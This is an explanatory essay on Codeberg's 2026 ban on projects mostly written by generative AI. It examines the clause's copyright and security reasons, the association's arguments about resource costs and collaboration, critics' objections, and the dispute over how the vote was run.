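# Why Codeberg banned mostly AI-generated code: copyright, licensing, security and the free-software commons

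## Codeberg, its rules and the July 2026 vote

Codeberg is a website where programmers store, publish and jointly develop free software. Codeberg e.V., a non-profit association in Berlin, runs it. In July 2026 the association's members voted to refuse projects whose code comes mostly from generative AI, and the ban is now section 2 (1) 7 of the site's Terms of Use. The clause gives two reasons: such projects have an unclear copyright status and few safeguards against harmful code. Codeberg announced the result on 23 July, the day after voting closed, in the blog post *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* by Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl. The post added a third reason, the protection of the "FLOSS commons". FLOSS is free/libre and open-source software, which anyone may use, study, change and share under a public licence. The commons is the shared stock of that software, together with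 the people and infrastructure that maintain it.

### Forges, licences and AI-written code

Codeberg is a forge, a site that hosts source code along with its history, bug reports, proposed changes and releases. The best-known forge is GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Each project has a repository, which stores its files and their full history. Codeberg uses Git to keep this history. Because Git retains earlier versions, deleting a large file does not by itself shrink a repository. To free the space, the owner has to rewrite the history or remove every branch that contains the file, according to Codeberg's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

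Forges also offer continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD). Each time somebody changes the code, the forge's servers build the program, test it and, in many projects, package it for release. A project with frequent changes and many supported platforms can therefore use a lot of computing time even if nobody downloads the result.

Copyright normally forbids copying or altering a program without the owner's permission. A free licence grants that permission to everybody in advance. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, require little more than that copies keep the copyright notice. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, also require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms and supply the source code. Forgejo (2023), the project whose software Codeberg runs, used Git as an example. If an employee passes a compiled copy of Git to someone else,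 the employer may have to provide the complete source, and may lose all rights under the licence if it fails to do so.

Both kinds of licence rest on copyright. Nobody can enforce licence terms on a public-domain work, which no copyright restricts, or license a work that belongs to someone else. This is why a free-software host cares who, if anyone, owns machine-written code.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and code and writes new text and code on request. Some programmers use an LLM only to finish a line now and then. Others describe a whole program and let the LLM work as an agent, meaning that the surrounding software allows it to edit files, run commands and try again when a test fails. Vibe coding is having an LLM write a program from instructions, with little or no human reading of the code.

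### The association and its earlier hosting rules

The "e.V." in the association's name means that it is a registered association under German law. Codeberg's *Bylaws*, which date from 2018, open by objecting that millions of volunteers create free software and then hand control over it to proprietary commercial platforms, most of them under US law. The association's stated purpose is to promote the creation, collection, distribution and preservation of free software and other free content, and it may spend its money only on that purpose. Codeberg was therefore founded to support free software and content rather than to host code for everyone.

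Donations and membership fees fund Codeberg. Individuals normally pay at least 24 euros a year, or 12 if they have little income. Most of the services run on the association's own hardware in a rented facility in Berlin, where another volunteer association supplies the network and rack space. Commercial providers handle backups and some other tasks. The forge software, Forgejo, is free software that anyone can install on their own server, so a project that Codeberg turns away can keep the same tools if its author runs or finds a server.

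Having a Codeberg account does not make someone a member of the association. Only active and honorary members can vote, and active members must be individuals. A company can join as a supporting member, which lets it speak and submit requests at assemblies but not vote. The general assembly is the association's highest body. It meets online once a year and approves, among other things, the platform's terms of use, which require a simple majority. Between assemblies, a presidium of at least five elected members oversees the association and appoints up to three of its own members to an executive board.

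Codeberg required a free licence for public content well before it had a rule about AI. *You can choose the copyright license* (Dr_Jeff, 2026) recorded the licensing terms in March, four months before the vote. They accept licences of the kind that the Free Software Foundation, the Open Source Initiative or Creative Commons approve as free, and exclude the Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations. Codeberg's licensing guide recommends MIT or Apache-2.0 for authors who want a permissive licence, and Codeberg asks every project to state its licence clearly.

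Authors who do not care about their copyright can instead use a public-domain declaration, such as the Unlicense or, for multimedia, Creative Commons Zero. Codeberg has never required anyone to hold enforceable rights in the work it hosts; it wants other people to be able to reuse that work without worry. But such a declaration comes from an author who has rights to give up, and it may be unclear whether someone who uploads AI-written code ever had any.

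Codeberg tolerates private repositories as an exception. It lets contributors to free software keep up to 100 MB of private content, is somewhat more flexible with heavy contributors, and tells people who don't contribute to any free project that they should look elsewhere. It also stopped offering mirrors that automatically copy repositories from other sites, because users who had only tried Codeberg out left them running, and over time the mirrors used a vast amount of traffic and disk space.

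For free-software projects there is no fixed quota, but anyone who expects to need more than the following should ask first:

- 750 MiB of Git storage (a MiB is about 1.05 million bytes)
- 1.5 GiB of packages, attachments and large files
- large amounts of CI/CD computing

Codeberg's administrators review larger projects and may deny service if they find the use unreasonable. Users cannot buy an exception, although Codeberg asks heavy users to consider a larger donation. Before July 2026, Codeberg could therefore refuse a project because of its licence or its resource use, but it had no rule about how the code was produced.

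### The vote

The proposal dates from 29 June 2026, according to *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg* by マリウス, a user who decided to leave over the new terms and the way ordinary users heard of them. A participant in *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects*, a thread on the Privacy Guides forum, quoted the proposal's title as "ToU extension to prohibit LLM-extrusions", which is blunter than the eventual clause. Members could discuss the proposals live at the annual assembly and then had 14 days to vote online. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) gives 22 July as the closing date.

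Members voted 358 to 144 for the amendment, with 14 abstentions, and Codeberg put turnout at around 50% of active members. The yes share was 71% excluding abstentions and 69% including them. Either figure exceeds the two-thirds majority that the association requires for changes to its bylaws, although this amendment did not need that large a majority.

If the 516 ballots came from "around 50%" of active members, the association has about 1,030 active members, or roughly 940 to 1,150 if turnout was between 45% and 55%. On the middle estimate, about 35% of active members voted for the clause, 14% voted against it and half did not vote. This is a clear decision under the association's own rules, and Codeberg considers the turnout high. It is weaker evidence of what Codeberg's users as a whole think, since people who only have an account could not vote. At the ordinary minimum fee, a thousand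 members would bring in 24,000 euros a year, before any donations or higher fees.

In a separate motion passed in the same ballot, the association pledged that the forge and its associated services will not use the code or data of projects and users to train generative AI. The pledge binds only Codeberg and its own services, not outside companies, whose crawlers still visit the site. It is therefore narrower than the ban on scraping code for LLMs that Posch (2026) described in *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects*. It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI* describes the motion more accurately, as a formal version of a promise that the privacy policy already implied.

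The same assembly also restricted cryptocurrency projects by adding a clause to the terms against "Content that harms the reputation of Codeberg, such as cryptocurrency related projects". Many readers took this as a ban on all cryptocurrency projects, as the proposal's title suggested. In the discussion that followed, reproduced in traeai's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency Projects*, the presidium endorsed a milder reading, in which the rule applies only to projects that actually harm Codeberg's reputation, for instance by scamming people. The proposal's author explained that the wording could not be changed once it had gone out to members, but that the presidium or the board could make small clarifications afterwards. The presidium added that members who wanted the rule removed could propose a reversal at the next assembly. The AI clause can be repealed in the same way.

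In late August, SourceHut (2026), another forge, referred to Codeberg's decision and announced that it would change its own terms on LLMs after a discussion with its users.

### The wording of the clause

Borisov's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* reproduces the clause in full. The clause forbids users to share projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools, and gives Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex as examples. Its stated reasons are an "unclear copyright status" (referring to points 1 and 3 of the same subsection) and "little safeguards to ensure that they do not include harmful code" (referring to point 5).

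Point 1 requires public content to carry a free licence, which tells others the terms on which they may use the code. AI-generated code can raise two problems here. If nobody owns the code, there is nothing to license, and a copyleft condition in particular would bind no one. If the model has reproduced another programmer's code, the uploader has licensed something that was never theirs. The two problems call for different evidence, but in both cases Codeberg cannot be sure that the licence file in the repository has the legal effect it appears to have. The reference to point 3 supports the same copyright reason.

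In the security argument, the term "harmful code" is ambiguous. It could mean malicious code, which is written to do damage, or it could also include vulnerabilities, which are unintended flaws that an attacker can use. Careless use of an LLM might produce many vulnerabilities without producing any malicious code, so the strength of this argument depends largely on which meaning the members had in mind.

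The cross-references tie the new clause to other requirements in the same list. Codeberg could already act against a project without a valid free licence, regardless of who or what wrote it. Under the new clause, moderators can act against a project because AI tools wrote most of it, without having to establish that it has a copyright defect or contains harmful code. The clause therefore also applies to projects with neither fault.

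As Borisov points out, the clause has no exception for AI-written code that a person has later checked. Codeberg's announcement describes the change as a prohibition of "vibe-coded projects", which is a narrower idea, since vibe coding implies that hardly anyone has read the code. The clause's wording prohibits a program that is nine-tenths written by an agent, even if the developer then reads and tests every line. A program that is nine-tenths handwritten may stay, even if the developer pasted in the AI-written remainder without reading it.

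Codeberg still permits a fair amount of AI use. Developers may ask an LLM to explain an error, suggest a function, draft tests or write some of the code, as long as its output does not make up most of the project. The test applies to the project as a whole, so one AI-written contribution does not disqualify an otherwise human-written program. The wording also does not cover software about AI, such as a hand-written tool for running language models. The clause does not define "mostly" by lines, files or any other measure, so developers near the limit have only the informal guidelines in Codeberg's announcement to go by for now.

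## Codeberg's case for refusing mostly AI-generated projects

Codeberg's reasons appear in three texts. The clause states the rule and two reasons for it in a single sentence. The proposal, pull request 1253, put the change to the members and gave its own rationale. (A pull request is a proposed change to the files in a repository, which others can discuss before someone accepts it.) The blog post of 23 July explained the outcome to the public at much greater length than the clause. The reasons differ noticeably from text to text, and an objection that refutes one may not affect the others.

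### The clause: unclear copyright and missing safeguards

Written out in full, the clause's copyright argument goes like this:

1. Public code on Codeberg must carry a valid free licence, and whoever uploads it must have the right to share it.
2. Only someone who holds the rights in a piece of code, or has the holder's permission, can license it.
3. People who upload mostly generated code usually cannot show that they hold any rights in it, or that the model did not copy it from somebody else.
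4. Codeberg therefore cannot tell whether such a project meets its requirements, and should not host it.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. A programmer who wrote a spreadsheet importer by hand can say where the code came from. For example, most of it may be original, with two functions taken from an MIT-licensed library whose copyright notice is still in the file. Someone who had an agent write the importer often can't say, even if they are honest and careful about licences, because the output normally arrives without a list of the programs it resembles.

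The programmer and video maker ThePrimeagen considers copyright the best of Codeberg's arguments, according to *Codeberg bans mostly-LLM-generated and crypto projects*, hotter.myaddr.dev's summary of his video on the ban. He worries that a model trained on copyleft code may reproduce some of it, and that a developer who unknowingly includes that code could have to change the whole project's licence. He said he would fully support the ban if copyright were the only reason for it.

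Codeberg's argument relies only on uploaders being unable to show that generated code has an owner and doesn't infringe anyone's copyright. Codeberg doesn't have to prove the opposite. A critic could answer the argument by showing that the law gives such code an owner and that models rarely copy, but not just by pointing out that nobody has found copied code in a particular project.

Getting from step 3 to step 4 also requires an unstated assumption that a host should reject doubtful code in advance instead of removing it when someone complains. Codeberg has a decent case for this. People who download a free program rely on its licence file and build their own work on the program. If they learn a year later that the licence has no legal effect, deleting the original repository doesn't help the programs that already include the code.

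The same reasoning partly supports limiting the ban to projects that are "mostly" AI-generated. If a tenth of a program is doubtful, someone can rewrite that part and keep the rest, which is still properly licensed, but little would be left to keep if nine-tenths were doubtful. This argument applies better to missing ownership than to copying, because a single copied function can infringe copyright even in a largely handwritten program.

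The security argument has the same structure:

1. Codeberg's terms bar harmful code.
2. A forge's ordinary protection against harmful code is that people read it. The author does so while writing, and other contributors do so when they review changes.
3. A mostly generated project may never have had such a reader.
4. Codeberg therefore has little assurance that the project is harmless, and should not host it.

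Borisov paraphrases this reason as a claim that AI tools lack adequate safeguards against producing harmful or malicious code. In the clause that members approved, however, the *projects* have "little safeguards". Better safeguards in the tools, such as models that refuse to write malware, would only partly make up for missing safeguards in the projects, such as a maintainer who reads every change.

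This argument depends on nobody having checked the AI-written code, not on that code being worse than human code on average. But the clause has no exception for reviewed code, so it also excludes some projects whose code has been checked. The argument covers those projects only if moderators can't tell from a repository whether anyone read the code, and so have to use the share of generated code as a rough sign. That is plausible, but Codeberg has not stated it.

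### The proposal: ethical objections to LLMs

The proposal's rationale apparently went well beyond copyright and security. The fullest account of it is hotter.myaddr.dev's *Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating*, which summarises a video by Theo, a programmer who had donated thousands of dollars to Codeberg a few weeks earlier and who opposes the ban. By this account, the proposal described LLMs as:

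- detrimental to maintainability
- trained on scraped data
- environmentally destructive
- backed by corporations that support war crimes
- burying the web in soulless content

This is a second-hand summary of an opponent's reading, so the exact wording and emphasis are uncertain. But Theo went through the pull request itself in the video, and the proposal's reported title, which includes the phrase "LLM-extrusions", has much the same tone.

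Most of these charges concern the technology and the companies behind it more than any particular project on Codeberg. If an AI company supports war crimes, that is a reason to avoid its products however good the resulting code is. A generated program with a perfect licence and a thorough review would still be objectionable, and so would a program that was only one-tenth generated. Taken alone, the ethical charges favour a ban on all LLM use, which is stricter than the rule members adopted.

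The complaint about scraped data is closer to the clause, but it concerns how AI companies obtained their training material, while the clause's copyright argument concerns whether the uploader can license the output. Training a model only on code whose authors had agreed would resolve that complaint, but the model's output might still have no owner.

### The blog post: costs that LLMs impose on others

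Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl begin Codeberg's blog post by arguing that LLMs are so expensive that AI companies shift part of the cost onto people who don't use them, through higher hardware prices, energy use and environmental damage. They say Codeberg bears some of this cost in three ways.

The first is crawling, in which AI companies use automated programs called crawlers to collect code for training. Codeberg doesn't object to people downloading its public code, and anyone can fetch a whole repository at once with `git clone`. The crawlers instead load the website page by page, including every filtered view of a project's bug reports and every file at every point in the project's history, even where the file hadn't changed. A project with 500 files and 2,000 recorded changes has up to a million such file pages, nearly all duplicates.

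Codeberg's servers run database queries to produce these pages, which slows the site for everyone. The administrators spend time on defences when they would rather work on new features, and the defences sometimes limit or block legitimate users too.

The second is the price of hardware. A type of drive that Codeberg bought for 700 euros "only some years ago" now costs 3,700 euros and is often out of stock. The authors blame the training and deployment of LLMs. Codeberg owns its machines, so rising cloud rents don't affect it directly, but it now pays over five times as much to replace a drive or add storage. At the minimum membership fee of 24 euros a year, buying one drive used to take the fees of about 29 members and now takes those of about 154, or roughly one in seven active members.

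The post extends this point well beyond Codeberg. It says the largest cloud companies have reliable supply agreements, while small charities, local co-operatives and research projects struggle to pay for websites and storage. Computers and phones are also getting more expensive, and people who can only afford a device with little storage end up renting more from a cloud provider. The post also mentions higher electricity and water bills near data centres, air and noise pollution, and lobbying for exemptions from environmental rules. In Frankfurt, it says, data centres already use 40% of the local electricity, and their operators want to meet further demand with fossil fuels.

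Only the third burden comes from projects that the clause would remove. The authors describe developers who work alone with an LLM but use as many resources as a large team. They change code constantly, run heavy automated tests and often publish large releases. Some of their projects have virtually no users, yet consume at least as much as some of Codeberg's largest community projects.

A person typing code by hand can make only so many changes in a day, but an agent can keep working all night. If CI/CD builds each change on six platforms, fifty changes a day could mean 300 builds, possibly for a program that only its author runs. The authors call these one-person projects "ghost projects" and do not think donations should pay for them. They say the large community projects use the same resources sparingly.

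Codeberg accepts that useful software needs storage and computing time, but it objects to heavy use that benefits hardly anyone. Donations are limited, drives have become more expensive, and crawlers already take up capacity, so each wasteful project leaves less for the others. Theo, who rejects most of the post, agrees with this part. According to hotter.myaddr.dev, he said he would have supported restrictions if the announcement had opened with the share of CI/CD computing that such projects use.

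Codeberg published no such share. Its post gives a price for drives and a percentage for Frankfurt's electricity, but no count of ghost projects and no estimate of the storage or computing time they use. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported that a "groundswell in vibe-coded projects" was consuming the platform's budget for both, a stronger claim than Codeberg made. The post's authors wrote that they see such projects, which the administrators are well placed to observe. The post also has no figure for how much money the ban would save.

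### The blog post: collaboration and the "vicious cycle"

The argument in the second half of the post doesn't depend on the cost of storage. It starts from the premise that free software is a social activity in which people share code, learn from one another and improve each other's work. Even very small tools matter to this activity, because someone else can reuse them and then begin to contribute.

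LLMs weaken this habit, the authors argue, by making it easy to write single-use software from scratch. A few years ago, for example, someone who wanted to sort old photographs by date might have found an existing tool, reported a bug in it and perhaps fixed the bug, giving the tool's author a tester or even a helper. Now they can get a new program from an LLM in minutes, and the existing tool doesn't improve. If they upload the new program, the public has two photo sorters, and nobody intends to maintain the second. In the authors' view, more code gets shared this way, but most of it has no maintainer and no real author.

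LLM use also erodes trust between contributors. Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, receive more low-effort contributions written by LLMs. Many senders mean well, but each contribution still takes a lot of time to review. It has become harder to tell whether an experienced developer maintains a project or an LLM produced it with no meaningful human oversight. Some people tell their LLMs to avoid recognisable patterns, which makes reviewers more suspicious, and people who did the work themselves then face accusations of using an LLM.

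In this passage, "licence laundering" means using an LLM to get the function of copyleft code without the copyleft duties. A model that has learned from a copyleft program may produce equivalent code on request. This mainly harms the original author, who gave the work away on terms that no longer hold. The clause instead concerns whether the new project has a valid licence.

Codeberg connects these points in a "vicious cycle". Reviewing poor contributions and dealing with suspicion makes collaboration more work and less rewarding, so fewer people contribute to shared projects and more generate programs for their own needs. That leaves more unmaintained software and fewer collaborators, which makes working together even less rewarding. In response, Codeberg wants to be a place where people improve software together, and to keep its "limited resources" for that instead of storing single-use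 programs that "would pollute our FLOSS commons".

A ban on hosting interrupts only part of this cycle, since people can still generate private programs or send poor contributions to handwritten projects. But it can make a project's presence on Codeberg some evidence that people wrote the code and care about it. Codeberg seems to have something like this in mind when it writes that the new terms send "a strong signal" about the projects it wants to support.

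The collaboration argument doesn't depend on how courts treat generated code or how many bugs it contains, because programs that nobody maintains or reuses do little for the commons even if they have clear owners and no flaws. But the argument applies to single-use, unmaintained software, which is not the same as software written mostly by AI. The clause also covers generated programs with several active maintainers, and the argument largely doesn't apply to them. The informal guidelines at the end of the post are accordingly more lenient toward projects with an active community.

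### How the reasons divide

| Reason | Clause | Proposal, as hotter.myaddr.dev summarises it | Blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid licence and right to share | Yes | Not reported | One sentence, on licence laundering |
| Harmful code | Yes | Not reported | No separate argument |
| Storage, computing and hardware costs | No | Not reported | At length |
| Maintenance, collaboration and trust | No | Maintainability | At length |
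| Environmental damage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conduct of AI companies | No | Scraped data, support for war crimes | Crawling, shifting costs onto others, lobbying |

The blog post barely discusses the clause's two reasons, and the clause omits the post's main ones. Readers explained the ban differently depending on which text they relied on. The headline of *Codeberg, l'alternative à but non lucratif à GitHub*, on the French site Developpez.com, attributed the ban to legal and security reasons, as the clause does. It's FOSS followed the blog post and listed crawlers, hardware costs and eroding trust. マリウス wrote that, by Codeberg's own account, the "actual problem" was resource consumption. A participant in the thread *Codeberg new LLM policy* on the programming forum Ziggit guessed instead that Codeberg was mainly protecting itself over copyright.

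The French reader wilk (2026), in *Blog de Codeberg sur la protection des communs contre les LLMs*, reported that the post did not mention copyright problems. The post does have a sentence on licence laundering, but it is easy to miss because it is only 30 words long in a post of more than 1,800.

The three authors chose to argue from costs and collaboration. They come closest to discussing security when they mention projects without human oversight, which they treat as a problem of trust. When they sum up what the votes mean, they again write about human collaboration and limited resources. In a note on his own copy of the post, Greshake Tzovaras added that some specifics might matter mostly to Codeberg but that the "meat" of the argument was general. This suggests that the three were more concerned about the effect of LLMs on free software than about copyright or malware.

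They also seem to object for reasons beyond the cost of disks. In discussing the other motion, the pledge not to train AI on users' code, they write that the association believes LLMs are incompatible with responsibly creating and maintaining free software. That belief would be a reason to refuse generated projects even when they take up almost no space.

Some of the mismatch has innocent explanations. Terms of use are a legal text, so it is natural to tie a new rule to requirements already on the list. The post linked to the clause, so its writers could assume that readers would see it and had no need to repeat its reasons. Whoever drafted the clause may also have cared more about copyright than the people who later announced it did.

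The members' motives are harder still to establish. The blog post came out after the vote, so it cannot have persuaded anyone to support the clause, although members may have heard similar arguments when they discussed the proposals at the assembly. The published result gives only the totals for agreement, disagreement and abstention. In the thread on the cryptocurrency proposal, which traeai reproduces, one participant asked whether voters had to justify their positions, and another answered no and linked to the association's election rules. The presidium stressed in the same thread that the membership as a whole had taken the decision, but that doesn't show why members voted as they did.

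The vote count doesn't show which arguments the 358 members who voted in favour accepted. All of them could have accepted every argument, or 150 could have been worried about copyright, 120 could have wanted to save resources and 88 could have objected to AI companies on ethical grounds. In the second case, no single reason would have had majority support, even though the rule did. Whatever their motives, the members approved the wording of the clause, which includes only copyright and harmful code as reasons.

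## The case for hosting AI-written free software

Some critics of the ban think a code host should accept any free software, however it was written. Others think a host has no reason to single out AI-written code because it is now at least as good as handwritten code. A critic can hold either view without the other. Someone who held only the first would have opposed the ban a year earlier too, but Theo Browne, the donor whose video attacked the ban, said he would have voted for it then, according to hotter.myaddr.dev. He dates his change of mind to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model.

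### Neutral hosting

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, argued for neutrality in *Codeberg Divides* (Ronacher, 2026), published the day after Codeberg's announcement. He wrote that he needs his infrastructure to be "predictable and reasonably neutral" towards the open-source software it hosts, but doesn't need it to be democratic. He accepts that Codeberg acted within its rights, but argues that a vote doesn't make a decision good, least of all for people who already depend on the platform. A majority can still decide that some projects and people no longer belong, and he thinks a democratic host without a clear constitution can be worse than a corporation in this respect.

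He presumably uses "constitution" to mean rules that protect users from a passing majority. More than two-thirds of voters supported the clause, so a higher voting threshold wouldn't have been enough. Codeberg would have needed a standing promise to host any lawful project with a free licence, which it has never made. Members can repeal the clause next year, which is some comfort to critics who hope to win that vote. But that power doesn't make hosting more predictable, because a project's status could change with every assembly.

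Ronacher also says he could not put a percentage on AI's share of his recent projects. He would prefer a complete ban on LLM involvement or, if the real problem is spam and heavy resource use, rules against those. Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, was also unsure how the rules applied to his work. He had spent at least five months building an operating system by hand, but its purpose is to make LLMs easy to run on one's own machines, so he asked Codeberg whether he could publish it there. The clause covers only AI-written code, so it would allow his project. But the informal guidelines in Codeberg's blog post discourage projects "heavily tied" to the LLM ecosystem, and give LLM-written tools as the example.

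SourceHut later adopted something close to the harsher line. Its new terms prohibit original content that people write with LLMs, including bug reports and emails, as well as software that facilitates the use of LLMs. Sakkinen would get a clear no there. SourceHut's rule is more predictable than Codeberg's but much less neutral, so it does better on one of Ronacher's two requirements and worse on the other.

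A neutral host can still let each project restrict AI. Gentoo, curl and Ghostty have all limited or banned LLM-made contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*. Under Codeberg's guidelines, users who send LLM contributions to a project against its policy may no longer be welcome. An advocate of neutrality could support that rule, since it enforces the project's choice rather than the host's.

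マリウス, whose essay set off a long discussion among programmers, goes further and compares the bans to censorship. マリウス writes all code by hand and owns no project in either banned category, but objects that a free-software host now judges projects by whether they fit a position it has taken, rather than by whether the code is legal and works. マリウス argues that a platform that bans an unpopular category to solve a real problem has a precedent for banning the next one. This is a prediction about how Codeberg will behave, and the evidence so far is mixed. The members restricted two categories at one assembly, but the presidium then endorsed a lenient interpretation of the cryptocurrency clause.

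マリウス proposes that authors tick a box if a repository contains LLM-generated code. Codeberg could then put those repositories on separate servers with quotas, charge for what they use, and display a notice that it doesn't vouch for them or approve of LLMs. Anyone who lied would face a permanent ban. This would deal with the costs fairly directly, although Codeberg would have to start selling capacity. It would help less with copyright, because a label can warn people who want to reuse the code but can't make anyone its owner.

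### Developers who work alone

Codeberg's complaint about "ghost projects" offended some developers who have never used an LLM. Codeberg wrote that many vibe coders "don't realize that they don't actually have a community around them". マリウス replies that most free-software developers don't have one either. They work alone, and other people request features and report bugs but mostly don't contribute code. マリウス has published small tools for decades without gaining a community, and thinks a personal project needs only a working build, ideally a licence and maybe a short explanation of what it does. マリウス adds that Forgejo is in a poor position to lecture anyone, because many of its contributors came from Gitea, the project it split from.

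Several widely used free software projects have depended on one main developer for years, including GnuPG, which encrypts email and files, the compression tool xz, and core-js, a JavaScript library that many websites use. Depending on one person is dangerous. In 2024, an attacker who had won the trust of xz's maintainer hid a backdoor in the tool. Still, few people would conclude that forges should have refused to host xz.

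A visible community is therefore a poor test of a program's worth. The clause doesn't include that test, though, and a solitary developer who writes code by hand can stay. Community matters only in the informal guidelines, which favour projects that have one. Suppose an LLM wrote nine-tenths of two equally useful programs, one with five maintainers and the other with one. The five maintainers can probably stay, while the lone developer depends on moderators treating the program as a small side project, which Codeberg discourages but will probably tolerate. The objection is strongest for this developer, who also has the most to gain from an LLM, with no colleagues to share the work.

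Ronacher argues that LLMs, used well, can help people reclaim control from large corporations, and that the open-source world should welcome them for that reason. With an LLM, a small group can now try to build a free replacement for a commercial product, even if it could never have written one by hand. SourceHut responds that private companies own the models and charge for access, so the group replaces one dependence with another. That new dependence matters less if the program still works and can be maintained after the group stops paying for the model.

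### AI-written code as an ordinary product

Browne agrees with Codeberg about wasted resources but rejects most of its other arguments, beginning with security. By hotter.myaddr.dev's account, he asked his live audience whether a random package made with current frontier models or one by a random below-average developer was more likely to be secure. About 90% chose the AI-generated package. He attributes this to the billions of dollars companies have spent tuning the models, which raised the minimum standard for everyone at once, whereas a weak programmer needs years of experience to improve.

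The poll measures what Browne's viewers believe, and they are not a neutral sample. It also compares the best models with below-average people, whereas Codeberg receives projects from all kinds of developers using all kinds of models, with and without review. The poll is weak evidence for Browne's explanation, but the explanation could still be right. If the models are good enough, a program that a beginner generates with an LLM and never reads might be safer than one the same beginner writes by hand and reads carefully.

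He also points out that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex refuse to build openly malicious software, while only the law stops a human from doing so. This answers the objection about harmful code only if "harmful" means malicious. Browne adds that attackers can use LLMs to find flaws in code on Codeberg whether or not its developers may use LLMs to fix them. That is true, but the clause allows LLM-written fixes in a mostly handwritten project. The argument is stronger against SourceHut, which lets developers use an LLM privately for security analysis but wants them to write the fix themselves. SourceHut concedes that LLMs find real security bugs and have made open-source software more robust.

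On copyright, Browne argues that anyone who can show a model without internet access reproducing licensed code word for word has a strong lawsuit and should bring it. He puts the burden of proof on the person who alleges copying, while Codeberg puts it on the uploader. He doesn't address the clause's other copyright problem, that the code may have no owner.

He also reinterprets Codeberg's worries about trust. If people can no longer tell an LLM-maintained project from an expert's, he thinks this suggests that the quality has converged. If contributors hide their use of LLMs, he blames hostile documents like the proposal. The conclusion about quality doesn't follow, because two projects can look alike to a visitor even when nobody understands the code in one of them. But he is probably right that hostility gives people a reason to hide their use of LLMs, and a ban gives them another. As evidence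 that AI-assisted work needn't be disposable, he cites two of his own open-source releases, a self-hostable video-review tool and an interface for coding agents.

Both Browne and マリウス cite Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development. On 16 July, while Codeberg's members were voting, Willison (2026) reproduced a message in which Torvalds called AI a tool like any other and "clearly a useful one". Torvalds conceded that its usefulness may not have been so clear a year earlier. He wrote that people who object can copy the Linux code and start their own version, or walk away.

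Linux supports the case for hosting AI-written software less than it seems to. DeVault (2026), in *AI in Linux*, counted just over 1,200 changes since September 2025 with an "Assisted-by" tag, most of them for patches that LLM tools wrote or helped to write. Linux takes in more than ten thousand changes every few months, so the tagged ones are a few per cent at most, and Codeberg's clause would not apply to such a project. It's FOSS adds that Linux developers review code unusually closely and tend to catch bad AI-written patches quickly. Torvalds's statement is good evidence that LLMs can help careful experts, which Codeberg doesn't deny, but much weaker evidence about programs that an agent wrote and nobody reviewed. When he tells objectors to go elsewhere, he also claims for Linux the same freedom to set its own rules that Codeberg's members claimed for their forge.

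### The dispute over procedure

The proposal was public, but the association debated it in a members-only forum that Browne could not read. マリウス learned of the result from a banner on the site and would have liked an earlier banner linking to a discussion or a poll. Even members had little chance to change the text at the assembly. One who attended recalled that the wording was already final and that each proposal got a short presentation and a few minutes of questions. This member asked about server load and got an answer about crawlers, which left open whether generated projects burdened the servers.

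According to hotter.myaddr.dev, Codeberg replies that volunteers run the association and lack the capacity to publish ongoing discussions, and that anyone who wants influence can join. A presidium member compared the forum to a novelist's draft or a lawmaker's unfinished bill, which the public can't read either. Browne thinks this is a poor fit for a project built on openness, and points to the public mailing lists where Linux developers debate everything.

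Membership costs only 24 euros a year, although voting membership is intended for active contributors to free software, according to Codeberg's membership page. In a newsletter after its 2025 assembly, Codeberg reported 786 active members with voting rights and more than 200,000 registered accounts, or about one voter for every 250 accounts. The real gap is smaller because many accounts are spam. One participant in the *Codeberg new LLM policy* thread estimated that half to three-quarters of new accounts were spam or advertising. Even so, most people bound by the terms had no vote.

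The fee is a smaller obstacle than not knowing that a decision is coming. Codeberg holds weekly online meetings that anyone can attend, and it had consulted more widely before, when it drew up its 2025 licensing rules after long discussions with members and the wider community. SourceHut discussed the idea openly with its users before its staff decided. Codeberg's users had less say beforehand, but its members had a binding vote, which SourceHut's users did not. Browne says he will apply for membership and argue his case from inside.

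### Helium's departure and the association's reply

K (2026), in *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto*, reported that the Helium web browser removed its mirrors from Codeberg in August, and gave both new restrictions as the background. The AI clause concerns how people wrote a project, while the cryptocurrency clause concerns what the project is for and how it reflects on Codeberg. The report doesn't establish how much each clause mattered to Helium, so the departure can't count as a protest against the AI clause alone. Removing a mirror is also much less disruptive for a project than moving its main repository.

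Ronacher expects "the center" to leave Codeberg, apparently meaning developers who neither reject LLMs nor rely on them entirely. A few departures can't confirm that, and other projects have arrived. In the forum thread *Haskell on Codeberg*, users of the Haskell programming language announced that GHCup, which installs Haskell's tools, had moved to Codeberg. The opening post mentioned the policies on LLMs and cryptocurrency and said Codeberg wouldn't suit every project.

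Codeberg's defenders would say much the same to its critics. Donors and members pay for the servers to support a particular kind of work, and they may decide what that work is. Codeberg has always turned away proprietary software and discouraged private storage, so it was clearly never meant to host everything. ThePrimeagen agrees. According to *Codeberg's LLM ban*, a summary of his video, he says that a non-profit that lives on donations should not have to meet the expectations people have of GitHub, and that different communities may have different rules. He takes this view even though he finds the clause vague and rejects the post's attack on single-use software. YouTube Summaries' *Codeberg's LLM ban, and the myth of being left behind* (2026) recounts a later panel discussion with him, in which the speakers called a diversity of approaches insurance for the whole industry. If heavy reliance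 on LLMs turns out badly, it will help that some communities kept working without it.

The critics can answer that the older rules concerned what the public could do with a project, whereas the new clause excludes programs that may offer the same freedoms. This changes the kind of rule Codeberg has, but it doesn't show that an association has no right to make such a change.

People whom Codeberg turns away can also run Forgejo themselves. A participant in the *Codeberg new LLM policy* thread remarked that anyone who can pay for an LLM can pay for a server, or else use GitHub. Running a server is realistic for an experienced developer. *CodeMirror's migration to Forgejo* describes how Haverbeke moved his code from GitHub to his own Forgejo server, including CodeMirror, a text editor for web pages, which he long maintained alone. Bug reports kept their numbers and the old links still work,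 but nobody can comment on the archived GitHub pages. A beginner would find running a server harder and might well go to GitHub instead.

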